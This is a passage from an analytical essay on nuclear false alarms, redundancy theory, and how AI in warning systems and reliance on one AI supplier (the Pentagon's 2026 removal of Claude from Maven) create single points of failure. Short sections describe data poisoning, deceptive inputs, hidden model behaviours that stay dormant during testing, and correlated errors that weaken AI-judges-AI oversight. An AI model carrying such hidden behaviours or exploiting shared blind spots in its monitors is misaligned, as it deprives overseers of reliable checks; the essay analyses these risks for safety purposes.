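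Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the fault and switched all 50 missiles to one centre. Security teams spent several hours inspecting the launch sites. The Air Force insisted that the missiles could still have carried out their wartime mission because an airborne crew could have launched them, though nobody had to test this. Air Force technicians thought the fault resembled others in Montana and North Dakota in the late 1990s, so it was probably a known weakness.

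### Person, sensor or luck

| Case | Person | Different sensor or route | Luck | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, dead lines | Power kept the bombers on the ground | Short-wave radio, by Chiles's account | The lines soon came back | Just over 4 minutes |
| 1979, test data | Officers spotted the mismatch | Satellites and radars showed no attack | No acute crisis with Moscow | Under 6 minutes |
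| 1980, stray twos | Officers disbelieved the screens | Satellites and radars showed no attack | The false numbers made no sense | Doubts within minutes; 33 minutes to stand down on 3 June |
| 1983, satellite alarm | Petrov judged it false | Radars could not check in time | A sceptical officer was on duty | Minutes, from memory |
| 2010, jammed network | Crews isolated the faulty centre | Inspections confirmed the missiles were secure | No launch order was needed | About 45 minutes |

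People contributed to every recovery, but in 1979 and 1980 they could reject NORAD's false warnings because sensor data reached them without passing through the faulty equipment. Only Petrov had to decide without a second sensor. The software check of June 1980, the only automatic safeguard aimed at a known fault, failed its first real test.

Some errors were also easier to recognise than others. The stray twos produced nonsense, which an alert officer could doubt from the screen alone. Engineers had designed the 1979 scenario to resemble an attack, so officers needed other data to reject it.

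The role of luck is harder to assess. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes staff's scepticism in 1979 to low tension, but the National Security Archive describes relations with Moscow as already difficult that year. Power held his bombers back in 1961 even though that alarm came at the height of the Berlin crisis, so calm relations can't have been essential every time.

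### What five cases cannot show

Five recoveries out of five would be weak evidence even if the cases were a random sample. A safeguard that failed 10% of the time would still succeed five times in a row 59% of the time, and one that failed 45% of the time would do so about 5% of the time.

These incidents aren't a random sample, because they all became public. SAC and the Pentagon kept the 1961 alarm secret for four months, and declassified papers revealed the alert of 28 May 1980 only decades later. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers. Its spokesmen guessed that the computers produced false data two or three times a year.

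Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, another 147 about possible threats to North America, and only four threat assessment conferences. One of those four concerned real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force had fired in training. No warning had ever led to a missile attack conference. Staff sorted harmless signals from possible threats every day and were evidently good at it.

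But none of the warnings came from a real attack, so the record can't show whether officers would have wrongly dismissed one. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right every time. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a genuine one. Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

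People also helped cause these errors, so counting only the ones they caught overstates how well human backup worked. Chiles blames a technician for the 1961 failure. GAO, Congress's audit office, blamed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 on lax test procedures as well as a faulty chip.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have expected failures like these. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to pause or improvise. Perrow used "normal" to mean built into the system, not frequent. A nuclear power station has both properties, while a university is complex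 but its parts are loosely connected, so its mistakes rarely spread.

Perrow doubted that better management could solve this, because complex systems need local staff who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures, and it is hard to have both. He also warned that safety devices add complexity. The 1980 alarms fit this warning closely, since the messages meant to show that the lines worked carried the false alerts.

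In the 1980s, the high-reliability theorists Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which rarely fail. They found leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of learning from small errors. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In their view, good organisation can prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

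Brown took a similar view in 1979, telling Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. The military also learned some lessons from the November 1979 false alarm, and NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, as it had in November. But test data had entered the system again in March, and SAC's bombers reacted more strongly in June than in November. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed poor management and inadequate computers. Repairs to the chip and the testing arrangements cost more than $16 million. False events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

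Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories with the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided more with Perrow. He argued that officials had learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual when the design of the command system was at fault.

Near misses can't settle the dispute, because both sides can cite them as evidence, either of a defence that worked or of an accident narrowly avoided. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since it sets no deadline for the accident it predicts. Still, it explains the origins of these failures well. It is less useful for explaining the recoveries of 1979 and 1980, which depended on deliberately built direct sensor links and on officers who knew how to use them.

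### How an extra backup can reduce safety

Sagan challenged high-reliability theorists' reliance on redundancy. His 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, describes three ways adding backups can make a system less safe.

The most familiar reason redundancy fails is a shared cause, which the beta-factor model quantifies. Sagan added that a new component can itself cause a failure. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, increasing a site's guards from one to ten raises the chance of employing such a person from 0.1% to about 1%. Similarly, each additional launch control centre in Wyoming added a transmitter that could jam the network.

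People may also try less hard when they know that someone else is checking. If two inspectors work independently and each misses 10% of faults, together they miss 1%. If each relaxes and misses 32%, together they miss about 10%, which is no better than one careful inspector. In the alarms of 1979 and 1980, people sometimes acted on a colleague's signal instead of on the evidence, as when Pacific Command launched its aircraft because a conference had begun. The alarms don't show whether anyone also tried less hard because others were checking.

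Finally, people may take more risks with a system once it becomes safer, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In the 1960s, SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy the whole force. By 1980, officials trusted the warning network enough to keep the bombers on the ground. This removed the risk of one crashing on patrol, but crews had to prepare for take-off on warnings that might well be false.

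Missiles increased the danger further because nobody can recall them after launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when US war plans began to include launching while under attack. Until then, commanders could have waited for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. The new option, which faster warning had made practical, increased the danger of a false warning.

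## Do AI systems in warning and communications create new single points of failure?

An AI system becomes a single point of failure when information or orders that used to travel by separate routes all have to pass through it. In a nuclear network, this could happen where software combines sensor data, summarises intelligence for leaders, or controls communications links. In each place, the connections around the software matter more than its accuracy, because they determine whether anything else can catch its mistakes.

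### Two sensors, one model

The two-sensor rule relies on radars and infrared satellites failing for different reasons. Sensor-fusion software combines their data by matching signals that seem to come from the same object, then produces a single assessment. A fault in this software can therefore affect the data from both, even though the sensors themselves are independent.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 events, where an event is anything that might set off a sensor, such as a glint of sunlight or a piece of debris. If the sensors are independent, both give a false alarm about the same event once in a million. Now suppose all their data pass through one model, which misreads both sets as an attack once in 10,000 events. The chance of a joint false alarm becomes:

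1/1,000,000 + 1/10,000 ≈ 101 in a million

Joint false alarms are now about 100 times more likely. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would only reduce their rate from 101 in a million to 100 in a million. The model would remain the main cause unless it erred less than once in a million events. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low would take about three million realistic test events without an error.

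The result also depends on what officers can see besides the model's output. The table uses the same invented figures and is based on the assumption that an officer who checks the separate readings always spots the model's error.

| How the model is connected | Joint false alarms per million events | If the model misses a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| No model, and both sensors must agree | 1 | Does not arise |
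| The model's verdict replaces the separate readings | 101 | No warning |
| Officers also check the separate readings, four times in five | 21 | They can usually still find it |
| Officers always check the separate readings | 1 | They can still find it |
| The model and both sensors must all agree | 1 at most | The model blocks the warning |

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, raise this problem in relation to China. China has both large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require confirmation from both. But researchers linked to its armed forces, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have published designs that merge measurements from several sensors into one output. Richter and Tom argue that such "fused verdicts" make it harder to trace a detection to a particular sensor, and that operators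 with only minutes to decide may prefer one confident verdict to two separate assessments.

They infer this from published research and concede that outsiders can't be confident about the rules China actually follows. They found little sign that fused results were only advisory or that a separate algorithm assessed each kind of sensor, either of which would reassure them.

Fusing data from several sensors can smooth out noise in one, keep the system working if another fails, and detect a missile sooner. The two-sensor rule deliberately gives up some of these advantages so that operators have a second, independent reading. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. If the software shows operators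 only the combined result, they can't check one sensor's reading against another's.

One proposed remedy is to have several AI models vote. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a "multi-model rule" in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study based on interviews with 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. The beta-factor model shows that voting helps much less when the models share errors. Suppose three models each misread the data once in 10,000 events, and two must agree before a warning goes out. If their errors are independent, the vote goes wrong about three times in 100 million events. If a tenth of each model's errors are common to all three, it goes wrong about 1,000 times in 100 million, more than 300 times as often.

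Models trained on the same data or provided by the same supplier might share far more than a tenth. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), a think tank, therefore proposes training a set of models on different types of data at different classification levels. Analysts would compare the outputs as evidence rather than accept any of them as finished intelligence.

### Several briefings, one summary

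Decision support can create the same problem less visibly, because a written summary often doesn't show where its claims came from. Suppose an intelligence chief, a regional commander and an adviser each tell the president that an enemy is preparing to attack. If all three staffs relied on one model's summary of the same images, the president has only one source, although there seem to be three.

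Independent reports can justify much more confidence that an attack is coming than reports that repeat one summary. Suppose the president starts with odds of 1 to 100 that an attack is coming, and each report is ten times more likely if one is coming than if not. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by ten three times, to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. If all three repeat one summary, they should multiply the odds by ten only once, to 1 to 10, or about 9%.

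The first half of this process, in which a machine's mistake comes to look like checked intelligence, occurred in a recent case. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that during the war with Iran a US special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format military officials trust, and circulated it.

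Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked into the report's origin. The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The case also did not involve nuclear command. Still, it is a real operational failure, and officials caught it by checking the evidence behind the report.

One NTI interviewee also worried that a language model could instantly produce a briefing so detailed and polished that a president might assume staff had already exercised judgment over its contents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, proposes that staff disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is a partial remedy, since disclosure wouldn't make a summary correct, but it would help readers count their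 independent sources correctly.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision-support software. The directive focuses on systems that use force, whereas decision-support software affects what people know when they decide to use force.

Accurate information can also mislead people. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike could end sooner. Support was 31.6% among those offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those offered one that would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but the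 share who supported using either one rose to 40%.

The survey tested how people respond to casualty figures and menus of options, and did not involve AI. Slovic and Lin's extension to AI is a reasonable inference. If the choice of options can shift support for a nuclear strike this much, software that drafts the options has influence that no check of the facts would reveal, so three advisers could each verify the casualty estimates and all miss it.

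### Software that controls the links

To route a message, a controller has to check which links are working, choose a path and instruct the radios and switches along it. Network-defence software needs similar powers, and may also cut off a computer or link that seems compromised. Both need authority over many links to work around damage, so a mistaken command could affect many links at once.

In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) consider AI that makes nuclear communications more reliable "relatively low risk" and probably stabilising, though they want more technical research first. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) also expect automation to help launch orders get through a damaged network. After an attack, software could test many possible links in the time a human operator would need to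 try a few.

Suppose a network has five independent links, each down a tenth of the time. All five are down together on one occasion in 100,000. Now add software that finds faults and halves the time each link is down, so that independent faults disable all five on only about one occasion in 3.2 million. If the software also shuts down all five by mistake on one occasion in 10,000, a total loss of contact becomes ten times more likely than without the software. Operators might not notice this for years, because on ordinary days they would see links down half as often.

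A faulty router couldn't easily cause an unauthorised launch, because crews would still check an order's codes. The greater danger is that real orders might not arrive, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Losing contact with a warning site can also cause alarm, as it did in 1961, and defence software could have the same effect if it wrongly isolated a site.

Designers can limit the damage by limiting the software's authority. They might let it open new routes but not close the last few, or keep some radios entirely outside its control. Shanahan warns that with advanced AI agents, which act on their own across several systems, enforcing prohibitions will be much harder than assigning tasks. The safety of a radio with no connection to the software doesn't depend on the software following a rule, but the software also can't repair or defend that radio.

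### Corrupted data, deceptive inputs and unfamiliar events

A machine-learning system can also carry a shared fault from the start. In data poisoning, someone alters the training data so that the model learns a mistake, which its owners may not discover until it causes a failure. Deceptive inputs target a finished model. An image change too small for a person to notice can make the model misclassify the image. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that training could reduce this weakness but nobody had a complete solution.

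Rosen and Anderson-Samways add hidden behaviours to the list of faults. These stay dormant during testing and appear only under certain conditions. Researchers have observed all of these faults in experiments with advanced AI models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that they could "plausibly" affect military decision support. If one did, extra copies of the model would offer no protection, because each copy would have the same fault. An attacker who could deceive a shared fusion model might also be able to avoid having to fool two kinds of sensor.

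Unfamiliar events can make many systems fail at once, even without an attacker. Horowitz and colleagues cite eight F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007. The cause was an ordinary software fault, not machine learning, but it shows how a condition that designers overlooked can disable a whole group of machines.

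Machine learning makes this harder to prevent because a model depends on examples. Developers have data on the heat signatures of many missile launches, but very little on failures of warning systems and none on a large nuclear attack. Shaw and colleagues conclude that AI could improve confidence in warnings only with synthetic data, meaning artificial records of events that haven't happened. A simulated attack contains only what its designers thought to include, and one interviewee in the study urged great care in producing and checking such data.

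Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. The European Leadership Network gives the example of a model that mistakes an unfamiliar atmospheric phenomenon for missiles, or missiles for a meteor. Years of faultless service in peacetime would be weak evidence that a model would avoid these errors if the conditions that cause them had never occurred.

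### The case that AI makes the network safer

The existing warning network produced repeated false alarms in 1979 and 1980 without any machine learning, so a fair comparison has to count the errors that AI might remove as well as those it might add.

Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or check a sensor's readings for odd patterns that suggest a fault.

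Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, suggest that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Designers have to trade one error for the other when they adjust the alarm rule and leave the information unchanged, but software that makes better use of sensor data could reduce both. Similarly, a smoke alarm that also measured heat could give fewer false alarms from burnt toast and still detect more fires.

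Fault detection may be the safest of these uses. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data could have flagged the false missile count of 28 May 1980, six days before the same fault led bomber crews to start their engines. Such a program would run outside the warning path and could neither block nor create a warning. It could still fail, as NORAD's own software check did that June, and it could do harm if staff treated the absence of an alert as proof that the system was working.

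Horowitz and colleagues add that well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis. They point to airliners and nuclear power stations, where automation has improved safety. The comparison supports automating routine, predictable tasks, but it is weaker for attack warning, because airlines learn from millions of ordinary flights and no country has comparable experience of nuclear attack.

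Supporters can fairly say that AI adds no single point of failure if the raw data and older channels stay available and people use them. For that to hold, the older channels can't run on the same computers as the AI or depend on the same software. Operators also have to compare the AI's output with those sources regularly during a warning, which takes time and staff, and they may stop doing so if they come to trust the model.

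These conditions are hardest to meet where states are most tempted to use AI. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to accept riskier automation. China may fit this pattern. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers, unlike American analysts, worried mainly about missing an attack. They also cite praise for a Chinese official who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. A government that wants AI because it has only minutes to respond is unlikely to spend much of that time checking the sensors separately.

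### Where the experts disagree

Experts disagree about how far AI has entered these networks. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Yet participants in the Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 workshop said it was already present in early warning and signal processing. Different definitions of AI may explain part of the disagreement. Hruby and Miller, for example, count older, rule-based software as AI.

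Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command brings both opportunities and risks. In June 2026 they found that the Pentagon was giving priority to other uses of AI, so the more pressing concern for now is that AI could affect nuclear command indirectly, through systems next to the nuclear network. Shanahan considers AI's spread into those systems "all but certain" and warns that leaders may not know it has influenced what they are told.

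Sources disagree more sharply about decision support. Hruby and Miller put it in the same "relatively low risk" group as communications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* lists decision support, strategic warning and adaptive targeting among the parts of NC3 likely to create the most risk. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021, before staff could ask a chatbot to draft an intelligence report, and the Chinese ship incident favours the Institute's assessment.

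The NTI interviews support both sides. The experts listed dangers, including false information that leads to "good decisions based on bad information", and benefits, headed by better warning. Shaw and colleagues report a range of opinions, not a consensus, so the study doesn't show how many of the 32 experts would accept any particular claim.

| Claim | Main evidence | How directly it applies |
|---|---|---|
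| A fusion model can defeat the two-sensor rule | Probability theory and Chinese research papers | Sound in principle, with no public test on a warning network |
| Corrupted data and deceptive inputs can mislead models | Laboratory experiments | Tested on other AI systems |
| An AI error can pass as checked intelligence | The Chinese ship incident | A real military case, outside nuclear command |
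| Accurate options can still distort a decision | Survey experiment | Tested on the public, without AI |
| AI will reduce false alarms | Software in development and expert opinion | A forecast |
| AI will keep orders moving through a damaged network | Expert opinion and civilian automation | Mostly analogy |

Armed forces could test the fusion problem more directly by replaying recorded false alarms through a model and comparing its outputs with separate assessments of each sensor. This test would show whether the model repeats known mistakes or adds new ones. It would reveal much less about a real crisis, when many systems would interact under attack. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture how the whole network would behave.

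## What happens when many military systems rely on one AI model or supplier?

An AI model can be a single point of failure for a whole organisation as well as for one network. If hundreds of programs query the same model, they all stop when it stops and all repeat its mistakes. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Anthropic's Claude, then the only advanced language model on its classified networks, while using it in a war. The case concerns intelligence and targeting, not nuclear command, but it provides unusually detailed evidence of how hard such a dependence is to undo.

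### How Claude got into Maven

Google, originally the Pentagon's main industry partner on Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over the contract. The project's main product is now the Maven Smart System, a platform that gathers data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web and helps staff turn it into targeting recommendations. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies.

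Anthropic says it began supporting the US military in June 2024, and it announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Its model Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026), so most of that use depended on both companies.

The war with Iran showed how much the military relied on this arrangement. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

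### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic's contracts had never covered using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

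The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having any say in how the military used its AI. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that one private company shouldn't control the military's rules. Defence officials may also have wanted a fight. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a source said senior officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed a public dispute.

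These arguments largely address different questions, one about what the model can safely do and the other about who decides. Kane and Chaudhry partly agree with both. They see problems in leaving such policy to a company, but think the Pentagon's limited ability to test AI undermines its claim to be the only judge.

### The ban and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months to remove it from military platforms. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. A Reuters report carried by WDEZ dates the formal designation to 3 March. The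 Pentagon announced it on 5 March, "effective immediately", according to Fortune (2026), which reported that the original threats came on the eve of the Iran war.

Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of a federal district court in California blocked the government's measures. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or telling contractors to end unrelated business with it.

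On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, which handled the challenge under the other law, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Katsas was describing a possibility Hegseth had raised, not an incident. In its February *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, its two limits had not affected any government mission.

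### Has the Pentagon really replaced Claude?

OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance under pressure from inside and outside the company. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. But in early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

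On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports that he admitted relying solely on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told CBS on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact.

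On 26 October, Toh and Mullins called it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement and "far from clear" that it had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology. But the two reports they cite on the struggle to remove Claude date from March, too early to refute what Michael described in September. Michael and Sankar both have an interest in the move looking easy, and neither offered test results comparing the old and new models.

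The two sides may also mean different things by "replaced". Developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of the prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) inside Maven. Palantir could send every new question to another company's model while still running workflows that Claude helped to write. Michael's 90% figure doesn't show how many of those prompts and workflows Palantir has rebuilt.

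### What switching cost

Supplier lock-in means that leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when it would rather go. The Reuters report of 19 March, two weeks after the designation, describes several sources of it:

- **Certification.** Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.
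- **Rebuilding.** A source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of Maven's software, and developers stood to lose the agents they had made to sift large amounts of data.
- **Reluctance.** Some staff delayed the change because they preferred Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement.

If Michael's figure is right, the Pentagon moved most of its work in a little over six months, much faster than Saunders expected. It still missed Trump's end-of-August deadline. The Pentagon may have moved this fast partly by testing less. Kane and Chaudhry report that it added seven suppliers without adding matching staff or facilities to evaluate them. Hegseth had roughly halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office in May 2025. A new board can waive testing rules that aren't set by law. A presidential memorandum of 5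 June 2026 also required the military to deploy new models within about a month.

The case shows that a determined government can change its main AI model in months during a war, though it loses some work and probably has to do extra checking. It doesn't show what would happen if the model disappeared on the first night of a campaign, because the Pentagon chose the date, kept using Claude in the meantime and had an offer from Amodei to help with a smooth transition. Some staff went back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel, a manual fallback of sorts, but they were doing office work with time to spare.

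Targeting would be much harder to do by hand at the same pace. Sankar, who sells the software, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day would take 50 people two weeks without AI, and one person four hours with it. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 4,000 hours of labour compared with four. A headquarters that had reorganised around the AI-assisted workload couldn't find the extra people within a few hours. It could strike fewer targets, a form of graceful degradation, if enough of its staff still knew the older method.

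### Different ways to lose a model

The Anthropic case combined a supplier's refusal with a government ban. Google's withdrawal in 2018 was an earlier refusal in the same programme. Outages, flawed updates and hidden defects are different problems, and a spare supplier helps more with some than with others.

| Cause | Likely notice | Does a second company's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier refuses some or all uses | Months in a contract dispute; none if the model itself blocks a task | Yes, unless the second company has the same limits |
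| The government bans the supplier | Up to the government; six months in this case | Yes, if the second model is already certified and connected |
| An outage | None | Yes, if it runs on separate computers and networks |
| A flawed update | None, and staff may not notice at first | Usually; so does keeping the previous version |
| A hidden defect | None, perhaps for years | Only if the second model doesn't share the defect |

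The beta-factor model shows why the hidden defect in the last row is the worst case. In the first three rows, staff generally know that something is gone and can turn to whatever else they have. A model with a hidden defect keeps producing answers, so staff may not know they need an alternative.

Refusals can also have a common cause. Google's staff objected to Maven in 2018, Anthropic set its limits in 2026, and OpenAI adopted limits on surveillance within days of taking over. If engineers at several companies share the same objections, one controversial operation could put several suppliers in dispute with the Pentagon at once. The June memorandum is meant to prevent this by requiring the government to end contracts with companies that restrict its use of their technology. Kane and Chaudhry say this creates an incentive to prefer suppliers with fewer constraints, at a time when the Pentagon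 can't independently verify what any of them deliver.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, avoids some of these risks. Sankar named Nvidia's Nemotron among the replacements. Once the Pentagon has its own copy, the developer can't withdraw it or force an unwanted update. But the Pentagon then has to find and fix any defects itself.

### Do several models solve the problem?

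Michael's main argument for using several models was that the lead in AI changes every month, so an armed force tied to one company might end up with an inferior product. That is a good reason to have a choice of models, but it doesn't automatically provide a backup. Michael reported that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, found xAI's Grok much faster, and that each suited different missions. If one headquarters builds its planning tools on ChatGPT and another builds its search tools on Grok, each tool still depends on one model. Another model becomes a backup for a tool only when someone has connected it to that tool, adapted the prompts and practised switching.

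The Pentagon's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, also relied on a single model, Google's Gemini, when it opened in December 2025 to serve more than three million people. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

A spare model can take over during an outage or a ban, but it can catch the first model's errors only if the two fail on different questions. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes, so that a vote among the versions would remove nearly all of them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used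 simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently, and eight failed together on a couple of inputs. The students hadn't copied one another, but different students made mistakes on the same parts of the problem because those parts were harder.

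Language models have much in common because companies train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make the same errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

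Checking one model's answers against another's is less reliable when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on about 0.33%. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They then give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions, so an officer who treats agreement as confirmation would be misled nine times as often.

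Using one model to grade another's work has the same problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Both studies used public test questions and models that are now old, so their percentages can't be applied to Maven. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how often its current models misread the same intercept or photograph. The Pentagon could measure this by giving all of them the same classified cases with known answers and counting the shared errors, as Knight and Leveson did. That count would be more useful than each model's accuracy score for deciding which two to pair. In the meantime, analysts can still use disagreements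 between models to decide which cases to examine more closely.

### What the models still share

As the Pentagon added models, it reduced the number of systems around them. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. The older systems were probably clumsy, and combining them saves staff from comparing screens. But a fault in Maven would now interrupt work that used to be spread over several programs, whichever model it was running. A dispute with Palantir would also be harder to resolve than the one with Anthropic, because Palantir owns the platform that every replacement model has to work with.

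The models also use the same data. During the Iran campaign, a US strike hit a school and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct AI error. If a database lists a school as a military building, eight models from eight companies may all repeat the mistake. Only a source outside the database, such as a recent photograph or a person who knows the site, could expose it.

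Two companies' models may also run in the same cloud provider's data centres, where a software fault or a physical attack could stop both. Toh and Mullins note that the military has in some cases become so reliant on a single vendor that it can hardly switch to another. They cite the Navy, which couldn't move a custom cloud off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. A list of eight suppliers doesn't show such overlaps, so the Pentagon would have to trace where each model physically runs.

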